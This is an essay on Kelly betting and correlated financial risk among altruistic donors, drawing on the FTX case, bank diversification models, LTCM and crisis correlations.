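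Someone whose utility is linear in money should bet more than Tom. On the 60% coin, staking a fraction f of her wealth multiplies her expected wealth by 1 + 0.2f each round. Because the tosses are independent, her expected final wealth is the product of these factors, so she maximises it by staking everything every time, however many rounds there are. This refutes a common defence of Kelly betting, that expected value is the right guide for a single bet but not for a series. *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility* also rejects that defence, and argues that the best reasons for using the rule all depend on logarithmic utility.

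Eden, Larry Samuelson and Steiner (2026), in *The Importance of Unlikely Events*, studied investors who choose a strategy once and keep to it for a long time. They showed that anyone with a constant η bets like a Kelly bettor who has the probabilities wrong. By their formula, someone with an η of 0.5 treats the 60% coin as if it won 69% of the time. A risk-neutral, or linear, bettor treats it as if it always won. Her expected value comes almost entirely from runs of luck that will almost certainly never happen, so she makes "choices that almost surely disappoint". Eden and colleagues do not say whether she is irrational.

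### Replies to Samuelson

Kelly's defenders accept most of this. *A resource theory of gambling* (2025) describes the dispute as one about whether every investor should use the rule, not about the mathematics. Ziemba calls Samuelson's points theoretically correct but replies that serious proponents never said the rule suited every utility function. He also relays the economist Harry Markowitz's argument that Kelly's rule is best in the long run for an investor who cares about the growth rate she achieves rather than the final sum. This preference is coherent but odd for an altruist, because the money itself pays for vaccines and researchers.

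The more practical reply is that the Kelly fraction is the most a cautious person would stake. Staking more makes wealth more volatile and typical growth slower, so it only makes sense for someone who values the rare large wins. Many professional gamblers stake less. Ziemba reports 1,000 simulations of 700 bets, each with an average profit of 14%. Full Kelly stakes turned $1,000 into a median of $17,269, but left $18 in the worst case. Half-Kelly stakes had a median of $8,043 and a worst case of $145.

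Most communities will never get seven hundred good bets. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* found that Kelly's advantage can take a very long time to appear when the bets are risky, as many business ventures are. A movement that makes a few large bets each decade therefore can't rely on long-run growth to decide how to bet, and has to estimate how much good different sums would do.

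The strongest reply for altruists is that almost nobody's altruistic utility is linear over the range that repeated all-in betting covers. Suppose a cause has $100 million. Ten wins in a row would give it $102 billion, and all the expected value of betting everything each time comes from that one outcome. If the cause ran out of useful things to buy at 100 times its present budget, ten all-in bets would be worth only 0.6 times as much as not betting. The linear bettor has to believe that the last million dollars would do as much good as the first. A small donor can treat utility as roughly linear over the range of her own donations without believing this.

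But someone who rejects linear utility doesn't have to accept Kelly. The best stake on the 60% coin depends on η:

| η of the community | Best stake on the coin | Typical growth per round |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | +1.5% |
| 1 (Kelly) | 20% | +2.0% |
| 0.5 | 38% | about 0 |
| 0.375 | 49% | −3% |
| 0 | 100% | ruin |

A community that accepted Berger and Favaloro's estimate of 0.375 for global health should stake about half its money on each toss, even though its money would typically shrink. These figures assume that η stays the same however rich the community becomes. If returns fall faster once the best projects have enough money, it should stake less.

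Logarithmic utility is also awkward, because it treats having no money as infinitely bad. Lynn suggests including in the gambler's wealth a reserve that is never staked. For a community, the obvious reserve is its members' future donations. If these are worth as much as the money it has now, a Kelly stake of 20% of the total is 40% of the money on hand. The adjustment is reasonable only if the donations would still arrive after the bet failed.

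### Whose bankroll counts

Kelly's gambler has one bankroll, but premise 1 of the portfolio argument implies that an altruist should apply the Kelly limit to everyone's combined money. The table below applies the limit to a community with logarithmic utility. The last column shows the value of staking one more dollar on the coin, on a scale where adding a dollar to the community's present total is worth 100 cents.

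| Share of the community's money on the coin | Typical growth per round | Value of staking one more dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | +0.2% | +19 cents |
| 10% | +1.5% | +10 cents |
| 20% | +2.0% | 0 |
| 30% | +1.5% | −11 cents |
| 40% | −0.2% | −24 cents |

A member who holds 1% of the money can stake all of it. If she were alone, losing would ruin her, and the Kelly criterion would limit her stake to a fifth of her money. But the community gains or loses only 1%. Staking her last dollar is worth 19 cents to the community, close to the 20 cents it would be worth to a risk-neutral bettor. This is the strongest case for the portfolio argument, which holds here even though there is only one bet.

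It stops working when other members back the same coin, which in practice might be one company's shares or a single cryptocurrency. If twenty members each stake their 1%, the community reaches its limit, and the next member to join them makes it worse off. If forty members bet, 40% of the money is on the coin and typical growth falls slightly below zero. Each member's bet would have been fine if she had been the only one betting. The community would not notice the problem by looking at its expected value, which still rises by 8% a round.

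Like Trammell's thousandth manager, a member should therefore find out how much the others have bet and add no more than the difference between that amount and the limit.

Winning also changes how much of her fortune a member should stake. Suppose she starts with 1% of the community's money and stakes everything on each bet, while the others keep their money in cash. She has an 8% chance of winning five times in a row, which would give her 24% of the community's money. From then on, she should stake no more than about four fifths of her fortune, even if nobody else is betting. If she won twice more, still staking everything, she would hold 56%, and the limit would fall to about a third of her fortune. Donors who become large in this way have been rewarded each time for staking everything, and they should stop doing so just after their longest run of success.

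### Bankman-Fried's case for larger bets

Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, argued for betting more than Kelly recommends. In a Twitter thread on 10 December 2020, he imagined someone with $100,000 who has a 10% chance of winning 10,000 times whatever he stakes. Under Kelly's rule, the stake would be about $10,000. Bankman-Fried said he would stake more like $50,000, because his utility was "closer to linear".

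His example was less extreme than his description of it. A person with linear utility would stake the whole $100,000. If η is constant, staking half corresponds to an η of about 0.76, which is closer to logarithmic utility than to linear. The odds are also so favorable that someone who repeatedly staked half his money on the bet would still typically get richer.

The economist Tyler Cowen interviewed Sam Bankman-Fried on 6 January 2022 for *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022), an episode of the podcast Conversations with Tyler. Cowen asked whether a utilitarian should be risk-neutral about social welfare, and Bankman-Fried answered, "Yes, that I feel very strongly about." Someone can be risk-neutral about welfare and still be quite cautious about money. Bankman-Fried told Cowen that he could see ways to spend billions of dollars a year extremely well, but also that effective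 altruists would need to come up with new ways to spend money before they could use all that they were going to have. That need is a reason to expect diminishing returns to money.

Bankman-Fried was more explicit about money in his 80,000 Hours interview, released on 14 April 2022. Wiblin, the interviewer, said that staking $10 billion on an equal chance of $20 billion or nothing would be "madness" for an individual but "not so crazy" for an altruist, though he added that it might be an even bet. Bankman-Fried replied, "Completely agree." He guessed that the world could absorb at least $100 billion before it risked running out of good uses for money. He also recalled giving FTX a 20% chance of success when he was thinking of starting it, and being the most optimistic person at his trading firm, Alameda Research.

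Critics took up these remarks after FTX collapsed. Constantin quoted the exchange with Wiblin in *Why Infinite Coin-Flipping is Bad*, a critique of Bankman-Fried's views on betting. *Risk neutrality in EA* drew on Constantin's essay and added that Bankman-Fried's foundation didn't behave as if returns were linear, because a donor who believed they were would give everything to the single best cause, and the FTX Future Fund supported several.

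We can only conjecture whether Bankman-Fried's views on risk contributed to the collapse. Haghani and White (2022), in *A Missing Piece of the SBF Puzzle*, proposed on 28 November, the month FTX failed, that his lack of risk aversion "perhaps explains better than anything else" the course of his story. They based this on his interviews and Twitter threads, and said they had never met anyone else who made important financial decisions with almost no aversion to risk. The interviews show what he said he believed, but not that he acted on it. The beliefs he described also can't explain the fraud, because a theory of how much of one's own money to stake doesn't justify staking other people's.

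### Was the reasoning valid for a large donor?

The argument fits his decision to found FTX better than it fits the gamble in the interview. A new company with a one-in-five chance of success can be an excellent bet for a community that has plenty of other money and loses only what the founder puts in. His position had changed by 2022, when Wiblin introduced him as the largest single source of funding committed to effective altruist and long-term future projects, with a fortune in the tens of billions.

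In the interview, Wiblin justified risk neutrality by saying that returns to doing good don't really decline on the scale of what any one person can make. Later, he cited an estimate that a total of $46 billion was committed to effective altruism, which Bankman-Fried rounded to $50 billion. The $10 billion in the gamble would have been a fifth of that. Bankman-Fried thought the whole community should be giving away a couple of billion dollars a year, so $10 billion was also about five years of giving at that rate.

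The gamble is a poor one even for a small donor, since its expected gain is zero. With logarithmic utility and a pool of $50 billion, it leaves the community with either $60 billion or $40 billion, which is worth as much as a certain $49 billion, so taking it is equivalent to losing $1 billion. A defender could say that Wiblin picked round numbers and that a real opportunity would offer better odds. The table below gives the lowest chance of winning at which a donor should stake his whole fortune on double or nothing, if the rest of the community's money is safe.

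| Donor's share of the community's money | η = 0 | η = 0.375 | η = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 50.1% | 50.3% |
| 20% | 50% | 52% | 55% |
| 40% | 50% | 54% | 60% |
| 80% | 50% | 59% | 73% |

For a donor with 1% of the money, the three columns are almost the same, so he can safely ignore the dispute about η. For a donor with 40%, or $20 billion out of $50 billion, they differ a lot. With logarithmic utility, the 60% coin is no longer quite good enough for him to stake everything on it, though it still is if η is 0.375. Risk neutrality was therefore the wrong rule for a donor of Bankman-Fried's size, but some bets above the Kelly limit could still have been right for him if returns diminished slowly.

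He did argue that they diminish slowly, pointing out that governments spend tens of trillions of dollars a year and that reducing the harm from one tropical disease can take a billion a year. If his money was going to global health, it was a small share of the relevant pool, which included everything that governments and other donors spend there. But he told Cowen that he was most excited about pandemic preparedness, and his foundation put AI at the top of its list. Wiblin's later estimate for such niche causes implies that a donor with $15 billion would hold between half and four fifths of the resources in those fields, and would have less reason than anyone else in them to treat his own losses as small.

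## When every member relies on the others to diversify

Bankman-Fried's fortune was too large for him to treat as one small stake among many. A movement of only small donors can end up in the same position, because if a hundred people each bet 1% of its money on the same coin flip, together they have bet all of it. Premise 5 is that the portfolio argument still holds when everyone acts on it. Whether that is true depends on what the other members are betting on.

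Applying the portfolio argument to every member may commit the fallacy of composition, which is to infer that what is true of each member of a group is true of the whole group. A spectator who stands up at a football match gets a better view, but if the whole crowd stands, hardly anyone does. Let F(k) be the expected good that a community does when k of its n members take a risky bet and the rest keep their money safe. The portfolio argument shows that one member's bet is worthwhile, or F(1) > F(0). Advising everyone to bet requires a different claim, F(n) > F(0). Inferring the second claim from the first is sound if each further bet adds about as much good as the one before, but it fails if later bets do enough harm to cancel the gains from earlier ones.

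### A hundred donors with separate coins or one coin

Suppose 100 donors have $1 million each, and each stakes all of it on an even-money coin flip with a 60% chance of winning. If each donor flips a separate coin, they end up with a total of $120 million on average, with a standard deviation of $9.8 million. There is a 1.7% chance that they end up with less than the $100 million they started with, and almost no chance that they lose everything.

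If they all bet on the same coin, the average is still $120 million, but the standard deviation is $98 million and there is a 40% chance that the cause loses all its money. Each donor has the same odds and stake as before, and can give the same reasons for betting.

The table below shows how the value of the gamble changes as more of the donors bet. Each figure is the guaranteed total that would do as much expected good as the gamble, assuming logarithmic utility.

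| Donors who bet | Separate coins | One shared coin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100.0 million | $100.0 million |
| 1 | $100.2 million | $100.2 million |
| 20 | $103.9 million | $102.0 million |
| 40 | $107.8 million | $99.8 million |
| 80 | $115.7 million | $74.7 million |
| 100 | $119.6 million | $0 |

When only one donor bets, the two columns match, so a donor who assumes that everyone else is holding cash can't tell whether the coins are separate or shared. With separate coins, every further bet helps and nobody needs to hold anything safe, so the portfolio argument involves the fallacy only when the coin is shared. Real bets usually fall between these cases. For example, if the coins had a correlation of 0.3, the standard deviation with everyone betting would be about $54 million.

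Logarithmic utility makes the shared coin look especially bad. But even if η is only 0.375, having all 100 donors bet on one coin is worth $88 million, which is less than they started with. The shared bet beats holding cash only if η is below about 0.26.

The donors could avoid the problem by choosing a rule for everyone instead of asking what each should do if the others' choices stay the same. If each of them staked $200,000 on the shared coin, the community would be at its Kelly limit and nobody would need to know who else was betting. *When to diversify?* uses some of this reasoning. It accepts that there is an argument for small donors to be orders of magnitude less risk-averse than large ones, but recommends a much smaller difference, partly because of what would happen "if everyone did this".

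### Copying, missing reserves and expected rescues

Members' bets become correlated most obviously when many members copy the same attractive bet. They may do so without noticing, since people who share beliefs and read the same advice tend to find the same opportunities. A bet that has already paid off for some members also attracts others, so a community may be most concentrated in an investment just after its best years.

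A community can also run short of safe assets when its members haven't copied each other. Suppose its donors are split equally among those who hold shares, property, start-ups and cryptocurrency, and they all assume the others have plenty of bonds. No single investment is crowded, but a recession could hit all four. Shared values don't prevent this mistake. If each of 100 donors independently has a 1% chance of deciding to hold a reserve, then on average one will, but there is a 37% chance that nobody does. To avoid this, someone has to commit to holding the reserve, and the others have to know about it.

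Members may also take more risk because they expect the community to bear part of their losses, a problem economists call moral hazard. Suppose a charity can stake its $1 million reserve on a venture with a 30% chance of returning $2.5 million and a 70% chance of returning nothing. The expected return is $750,000, so the charity should decline. But if it expects a large donor to replace a lost reserve, it can expect to end up with 0.3 × $2.5 million + 0.7 × $1 million = $1.45 million. The donor's expected cost is $700,000, so together they can expect to be $250,000 worse off than if the charity had done nothing.

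A manager who counted everyone's money equally, as premise 1 requires, would turn the venture down. But people often care most about their own project, or believe it is the best use of the money. The portfolio argument may make this worse by leading them to think that their own failure doesn't matter much. Moral hazard is familiar from insurance and banking, but one can only guess how strong it is among altruists.

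Rescues are also least dependable when many members need them. Suppose ten charities each have a 10% chance of losing $1 million, and a donor has $3 million set aside to help. If their losses are independent, the chance that $3 million is too little is 1.3%. If they always fail together, the chance is 10%, and the donor can save only three of the ten when they do.

### Adding bets and dividing a stake

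80,000 Hours argues that hundreds of people will succeed if thousands try. This relies on the idea that there is safety in numbers. Paul Samuelson, the critic of Kelly's rule, attacked a version of this idea in his 1963 paper *Risk and Uncertainty*. He recalls offering some colleagues at lunch a coin-toss bet that would win them $200 or lose them $100. One refused because he would feel the loss more than the gain, but said he would accept 100 such bets.

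The colleague's chance of losing money over 100 tosses would be below one in a thousand. Samuelson objected that the colleague was considering the chance of a loss but not its size, which could now be as much as $10,000. He proved that someone who would refuse a single bet at every level of wealth he might reach during a series should refuse the whole series. The proof works backwards from the last toss. Whatever happens in the first 99 tosses, the colleague would rather not make the last one, so 100 tosses are worse than 99. By the same reasoning, 99 are worse than 98, and so on down to none.

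What the colleague should have asked for, Samuelson wrote, was 100 bets of $1 against $2.

| Bets on separate tosses | Average gain | Standard deviation | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bet of $100 | $50 | $150 | $100 |
| 100 bets of $100 | $5,000 | $1,500 | $10,000 |
| 100 bets of $1 | $50 | $15 | $100 |

Insurers work in the same way. A company that insures twice as many ships can lose up to twice as much. Its owners reduce their risk by selling some of their shares to new owners, so that each bears a smaller part of every loss.

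The theorem is narrower than the phrase "fallacy of large numbers" suggests. Samuelson admitted in a footnote that a long series might be worth accepting if winning would make someone rich enough to welcome the later bets, and if losses at the lowest levels of wealth were not infinitely bad. Ross (1999), in *Adding Risks*, also argued that accepting a long series of good bets is compatible with expected utility theory. The colleague's refusal was unusually cautious, since anyone with logarithmic utility and more than $200 in wealth would take the single bet.

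An altruistic community can both divide its stake and add bets. It divides a stake when it spreads a given sum over more bets, as the hundred donors did by using separate coins. This reduces risk only if the bets are separate, because a hundred $1 bets on the same toss amount to one $100 bet. The community adds bets when more of its members leave safe jobs for risky ones. If four engineers found start-ups, the standard deviation of the number of researchers they can support is about 44, and if 400 do so it is about 436. The average grows faster, from 20 researchers to 2,000, but the cause's total funding still becomes more uncertain in absolute terms. A movement that grows by recruiting members who bring their own money and bets does both at once, like an insurer that doubles its ships and its owners together.

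The 400th start-up is therefore justified only if the cause would accept it as a single bet. It would if the start-up has a good expected return, is small beside the cause's total and is independent of the rest. Samuelson's theorem then supports the portfolio argument, because if the cause would accept each bet in a series at every total it might reach, it should accept the whole series. A bet that the cause should refuse doesn't become acceptable when it is one of many. Hundreds of successes among thousands of attempts are a reason to try only if they are worth the resources used by all the attempts.

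### Banks that diversify into the same assets

*Diversification at financial institutions and systemic crises* (Wagner, 2010) showed that diversification can make each bank safer while making banks more likely to fail together. In the model, two banks each hold one asset. The assets are independent, and each is equally likely to be worth anything from zero to s. A bank fails if its holdings are worth less than d. The banks can diversify by swapping part of their assets.

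Cadenas, Gzyl and Park (2020), in *How dark is the dark side of diversification?*, give general formulas for this model. If each bank swaps a fraction r of its asset, with r between d/s and one half, then

chance that a given bank fails = (d/s)² / [2r(1 − r)],

chance that both fail = (d/s)² / (1 − r).

For d/s = 0.1, these formulas and the case without a swap give the following results.

| Fraction swapped | A given bank fails | Both banks fail |
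|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 1% |
| 20% | 3.1% | 1.25% |
| 50% | 2% | 2% |

After a 50% swap the banks are identical, so if one fails the other does too. In this example, a 50% swap is worse than no swap only if a joint failure does more than 18 times as much harm as a single one. But a 20% swap is better than a 50% swap once a joint failure is more than five times as harmful, because it gives each bank most of the safety while keeping the two different. Wagner found that if joint failures are harmful enough, the best amount of diversification can be arbitrarily low.

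*Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (Beale, Rand and colleagues, 2011) extended the question to systems with more banks and assets. In the model, each bank chooses how to spread its money and fails if its losses pass a threshold, and the cost to the economy rises faster than the number of banks that fail. A bank that wants only to survive will spread its money as widely as it can. If all banks do this, they end up with the same portfolio and take losses at the same time. The model's regulator would rather have banks diversify in different ways. The banks' exposure to risk and the differences between their holdings largely explained the expected cost of multiple failures. In a Harvard press release, *A plan for better banking* (2011), Andrew Sheng, an adviser to China's banking regulator, summed up the finding as "individual bank-risk diversification does not add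 up to system diversification".

Cadenas and colleagues accept Wagner's mathematics but question the choice of risk measure. Many banks and regulators use value at risk, the loss that a bank will exceed only with a small, fixed probability. By this measure, diversification generally reduces the risk to each bank and to the system when the banks swap equal amounts, so a regulator would have reason to encourage it. Cadenas and colleagues also point out that an equal swap leaves the banks' combined assets unchanged, so the chance that the two together hold less than 2d is 2% before and after the swap.

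This last result limits what altruists can learn from the banks. If the good done depends only on the community's total, as premise 1 says, two donors who swap half their shares neither help nor harm the cause. A hundred donors who each own a different company are collectively as diversified as a hundred who each own a little of every company. Wagner's warning applies to altruists when it also matters whether particular funders survive. If a field's charities need at least one large funder to stay open, the swap raises the chance of having none from 1% to 2%. But a charity that depends on one funder and can't find another is safer if that funder diversifies.

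### Offsetting other members' risks

If only the total matters, some members can offset the risks that others take. Trammell therefore advises members without start-ups to invest especially cautiously. In his example, a community that could hold only shares and bonds would ideally hold 60% shares and 40% bonds, and start-ups carry twice as much market risk as shares. If the community has 30% of its money in start-ups, it already has as much market risk as it wants, so members without start-ups should hold only bonds.

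The same calculation shows the limits of this remedy. If start-ups make up a fraction s of the community's money and have a beta of 2, the other members need an average beta of (0.6 − 2s)/(1 − s).

| Share of the community's money in start-ups | What the other members should hold |
|---|---|
| 0% | 60% shares, 40% bonds |
| 10% | 44% shares, 56% bonds |
| 30% | Bonds only |
| 50% | Bonds, plus a bet against the market equal to 80% of their money |
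| 80% | Bonds, plus a bet against the market equal to five times their money |

These figures are somewhat too cautious, because the extra reward founders earn would justify a little more market risk. But they show that offsetting works well only while risky holdings are a fairly small part of the total. Few charitable donors could safely bet five times their money against the stock market, since they could lose everything if it rose.

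When the community depends on a handful of companies, their idiosyncratic risk doesn't average out either. In that case, Trammell wants other donors to look for investments that tend to rise when those companies' industries fall. Such investments may be hard to find. *Uncorrelated investments for altruists* considers commodity funds, though these usually charge higher fees than share or bond funds.

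Offsetting also takes more coordination than the portfolio argument seems to require. Members have to agree roughly on how risky the total portfolio should be, even though they disagree about η. They also need to know what the others own, how much of it will go to the cause, and who else is offsetting. Suppose 100 equal donors each hold 70% shares and the right figure is 60%. If about 14 of them switch entirely to bonds, the community reaches its target. If 50 of them do the same, the community's shareholding falls to 35%. Advising members to invest as cautiously as possible can therefore also be a fallacy of composition, if enough of them follow the advice.

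Large donors could make this easier by publishing their holdings and how much they plan to give, so others could see the gap. A pooled fund could then make the offsetting investments for everyone. Its managers would have to tolerate criticism, because in good years the fund would earn less than the donors it was protecting.

There is little evidence that anyone deliberately reduces their correlation with other donors. In *Seeking feedback on new EA-aligned economics paper*, Harris asked whether readers knew of people taking specific steps to do so, and no one replied with an example. *When to diversify?* recommends that most effective altruists make their investments as uncorrelated with the community's as they reasonably can, which might mean holding less in technology shares and cryptocurrency, but this doesn't show that anyone followed the advice.

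In *AI stocks could crash*, Benjamin Todd (2024), a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, warned that the wealth of many AI safety donors rises and falls with AI shares. He disclosed that about half of his own share investments were in AI companies, because he thought the market undervalued them. He also said some donors held AI shares deliberately, to have more money if AI advanced quickly. These donors may have good reasons, but their holdings add to the community's main risk.

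Lewars gives more recent evidence in *Most donors get risk wrong*. Staff at the AI company Anthropic could sell some of their shares in April 2026, but so many kept them that buyers couldn't get as many as they wanted. Not all of these employees plan to give their money away, and those who do may have kept their shares because they expected the price to rise, as it did. Still, this was an unusually easy opportunity to diversify.

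Some donors may have privately offset the movement's correlated bets, for example by moving into bonds. But donors rarely publish their portfolios, and other members can't take these moves into account unless they know about them.

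## Why separate bets fail together in a crisis

Members of a community who want to offset one another's risks need to know how closely their bets are correlated, but most of their evidence comes from ordinary years. Correlations are usually higher in a crisis, so a community that has looked well diversified for a decade can lose money on most of its bets in the same month.

### Correlations in calm and in crisis

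Longin and Solnik (2000), in *Extreme Correlation of International Equity Markets*, studied monthly returns on the American, British, French, German and Japanese stock markets from 1959 to 1996. The American and British markets had a correlation of 0.52 over the whole period. Longin and Solnik then estimated separate correlations for large falls and large rises, and compared them with what they would expect if returns followed a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a constant correlation. In that case, the correlation among extreme returns shrinks towards zero as the returns become more extreme.

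| Size of the monthly move (percentage points from the average) | Correlation in falls | Correlation in rises | Expected under a normal distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| More than 3 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| More than 5 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| More than 8 | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| More than 10 | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.21 |

Large rises are roughly as correlated as the bell curve predicts, but large falls are much more correlated. The American market showed the same pattern with the other three, although the difference between falls and rises was not statistically significant for Japan. The individual figures are rough, since only about 20 to 30 of the 456 months counted as extreme. Still, they suggest that spreading money across countries helps least in bad months, when a community has less money and each dollar is worth more.

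Measured correlations can also rise in a crisis when nothing about the link between two markets has changed. Forbes and Rigobon (1999), in *No Contagion, Only Interdependence*, showed why. Suppose that the return y in one market depends on the return x in another:

y = α + βx + ε,

where ε stands for everything else that moves y. The square of their correlation is the share of y's variance that comes from x. If x becomes more volatile while β and the variance of ε stay the same, this share grows and so does the correlation. Let ρ be the correlation in normal times and let δ be the proportional rise in the variance of x. The correlation measured in the crisis is then

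ρ* = ρ · √[(1 + δ) / (1 + δρ²)],

and an economist can recover the original correlation with

ρ = ρ* / √[1 + δ(1 − ρ*²)].

If two markets normally have a correlation of 0.3 and the volatility of the first doubles, its variance quadruples and δ is 3. The measured correlation rises to 0.53, and the correction brings it back to 0.3.

Forbes and Rigobon applied the correction to the Hong Kong crash of October 1997. They looked for contagion, which they defined as a significant strengthening of the link between two markets after a shock. Without the correction, Hong Kong's average correlation with 27 other markets rose from 0.20 to 0.53 in the month after the crash began, and 15 of those markets showed contagion. With the correction, the average rose from 0.22 to 0.32, and only Italy showed contagion. They found similar results for the American crash of 1987 and the Mexican crisis of 1994.

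These results are weaker evidence against contagion than the paper's title suggests. A single month contains few observations, so the test can miss large changes. For example, Hong Kong's corrected correlation with France was 0.60 in the crisis month, compared with 0.30 for the whole period, and the test still found no contagion. The correction also assumes that the trouble starts in one of the two markets and that no unobserved shock affects both.

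For a donor, though, a higher correlation is dangerous whether or not the underlying link has changed. Suppose a community has 100 equal ventures, and each gets a tenth of its variance from the same industry and the rest from its own luck. The correlation between any two is 0.1, so together they provide as much diversification as 9.2 independent bets. If the industry's volatility doubles and nothing else changes, the correlation rises to 0.31 and the equivalent number of independent bets falls to 3.2. Each venture's standard deviation grows by only 14%, which founders who watch only their own companies would hardly notice, but the standard deviation of the community's average result nearly doubles.

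The dispute about contagion matters more to someone trying to predict the next crisis. If the links between assets stay the same, a long record that includes some bad years will show them. Loretan and English (2000), in *Evaluating changes in correlations during periods of high market volatility*, found that a constant link could explain most of the quarterly changes in the correlation between British and German shares during the 1990s. They warned against estimating correlations from short, calm periods. In their simulation, two assets had a true correlation of 0.5, but the measured correlation in the calmest quarters was typically 0.36. If crises create new links, even a long record may understate the risk.

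### Common holdings and forced sales

In the simplest case, losses spread because several investors own the same asset. They spread further if some of them borrowed to buy it, because lenders may force them to sell, which lowers the price for everyone else.

Suppose a fund buys $100 of assets with $4 of its own money and $96 of borrowed money. If the assets lose 1% of their value, it has $99 of assets and only $3 of its own money. A lender that insists on the original ratio of assets to own money will let it hold only $75 of assets, so it has to sell $24 worth, almost a quarter of its holdings. If those sales push prices down by another 1%, the fund has to sell again, and so do other borrowers with similar assets.

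Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), an American hedge fund, had borrowed on about this scale. Its collapse prompted the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, a committee of senior American financial officials, to publish *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999). LTCM earned about 40% in both 1995 and 1996. It had $4.8 billion of capital at the start of 1998 and more than $125 billion of assets that August.

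The fund had over 60,000 trades on its books, and many of them were versions of one bet, that the price gap between safe assets and riskier or less easily sold ones would narrow. It had seemed well diversified, with trades spread across North America, Europe and Asia, and it maintained that its returns were essentially uncorrelated with share prices. On 17 August 1998, Russia devalued its currency and stopped paying some of its debts. Investors around the world rushed into safe assets, and the gaps widened at the same time.

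Loretan and English report that the average correlation between yield spreads, the gaps between bond yields, rose from 0.11 in the first half of 1998 to 0.37 after the Russian crisis. At a correlation of 0.11, any number of equally risky bets provides at most as much diversification as about nine independent ones. At 0.37, the limit is fewer than three. Jorion (2000), in *Risk management lessons from Long‐Term Capital Management*, concluded that the fund had severely underestimated its risk because it relied on a short history and concentrated its bets.

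LTCM lost $1.8 billion in August, leaving it with $2.3 billion. Its positions were so large that it then struggled to sell them. The fund lost more than 90% of its capital in 1998, according to *Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), a report by the US government's audit office, the GAO. The report says the Federal Reserve feared that if LTCM and others holding similar positions sold them rapidly, they would endanger already unsettled markets. On 23 September, fourteen banks and brokerage firms agreed to put in about $3.6 billion in return for 90% of the fund. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York hosted the talks, but the Fed lent no money of its own, according to Fleming and Liu's *Near Failure of Long-Term Capital Management*.

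Investors can also end up with the same holdings without meaning to. In the week of 6 August 2007, several successful hedge funds that chose shares by computer suffered record losses, although they had balanced their purchases with bets on falling prices so that movements in the whole market would hardly affect them. The main American share index rose on the first two days of the losses.

Khandani and Lo had no access to the funds' records, so *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (2007) simulates a simple strategy of the same general kind. Each day it bought shares that had done worse than average the day before and bet against those that had done better. Its average daily return had fallen from 0.57% in 1998 to 0.15% in 2006 as competition grew. To match the 1998 return, a fund would have needed long and short positions worth about eight times its capital.

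| Date in August 2007 | Return with the legal minimum of capital | Return with positions worth eight times capital |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday 8 | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday 10 | +5.92% | +23.67% |

Khandani and Lo proposed that a large fund had sold its shares quickly, perhaps to meet losses on mortgage-related investments. This moved prices against other funds that had built similar portfolios from the same historical data and risk models. Those funds then cut their positions, which caused more losses on Thursday. A fund that had borrowed heavily and sold everything that evening would have lost about a quarter of its money in three days and missed Friday's recovery. The strategy without extra borrowing lost only 0.43% over the week.

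The rapid rebound supports their explanation, which they stressed was tentative, since a lasting fall in the value of the shares would not have reversed in a day. *What happened to the quants in August 2007?* (2011), their follow-up study using more detailed trading data, found signs that the trouble began in July and lasted until the end of the year.

Their strategy had shown no sign of stress in August 1998, when LTCM was collapsing. By 2007, more firms combined share trading with bond and credit trading, so losses in one market could force sales in the other. A long record of past correlations would not have shown a new link like this.

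### Direct claims and loss of confidence

Institutions that own different assets can still cause each other to fail if they hold claims on one another. *Financial Contagion* (Allen and Gale, 2000) models banks in four regions that keep deposits with banks in other regions. In any period, unusually many customers want their money in two regions, and unusually few do in the other two. Banks in the regions with high demand withdraw their deposits from the others, which can easily spare the cash. This leaves everybody better off than if each region kept a larger reserve of its own.

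The arrangement fails when the regions together need more cash than they have. The banks' withdrawals from one another then cancel out, because they move cash around without creating any. Some bank has to end its long-term investments early, at a loss. If it fails, neighbouring banks' deposits with it lose value, and those banks may fail too.

Whether the crisis spreads depends on which regions owe money to which, and how much. Suppose one region's failure costs the other three a total of $12 million, and each of them can survive a loss of $5 million. If the failed region owes the three equal amounts, each loses $4 million and survives. If it owes everything to one neighbour, that neighbour also fails and passes losses on to its own creditors. Allen and Gale show that a shock can spread through the whole system when each region has large claims on a single neighbour, while a shock of the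 same size stops where it started when every region has claims on all the others. It also stops there if the regions have only small claims on one another.

Allen and Gale assumed that everyone knows how the economy works and which regions are in trouble. They acknowledged that, without this knowledge, a crisis in one region could lead people to expect a crisis in another, withdraw their money, and so cause it. A related loss of confidence hurt LTCM. As news of its losses spread in September 1998, lenders that had been flexible demanded as much collateral as they could get, and many tried to value its positions at what a hurried sale might fetch. By protecting themselves, the lenders together drained the cash the fund needed to survive.

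### How losses spread through a movement that runs on grants

A movement of donors and charities has similar channels. The closest parallel is common holdings, such as in 2022, when many donors had their fortunes in the same few companies and cryptocurrencies.

Charities that share a funder face something like a forced sale. Suppose ten charities each spend $1 million a year. One large funder supplies $6 million of the total, split equally, and smaller donors supply the other $4 million. If the large funder halves its grant to one charity, that charity needs another $300,000, and the smaller donors can fill the gap by giving 7.5% more. If it halves all ten grants, the charities need $3 million, and the same donors would have to give 75% more. The charities compete for the same donors, as LTCM and its imitators competed for the same buyers, and those that can't raise enough have to lay off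 staff.

Organisations have direct claims on one another when they fund, house or employ each other. A large funder might give $1 million to a smaller grant-maker, which passes it to a research group, which spends it on a contractor. All three recipients report an income of $1 million, so the field seems to have received $3 million when it has received only $1 million. If the first funder stops giving, all three lose that income. Charities can lend each other money or staff during a temporary shortage, but this can't make up for a fall in the whole field's income.

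Confidence matters because outsiders often judge a movement as one group. A donor who can't tell which charities are sound may stop giving to all of them after a scandal at one, even if their work and finances are unrelated.

The analogy with finance is weakest on debt. Charities seldom borrow to buy assets, and grants aren't loans that funders can call in. No lender forces an endowment that loses 1% to sell a quarter of its investments. The main exception is a clawback, in which a bankrupt company's estate recovers money the company gave away. Donors who have borrowed against their shares may also have to sell at a bad time. For most grants, though, a crisis unfolds over months, so funders have time to discuss which projects to rescue.
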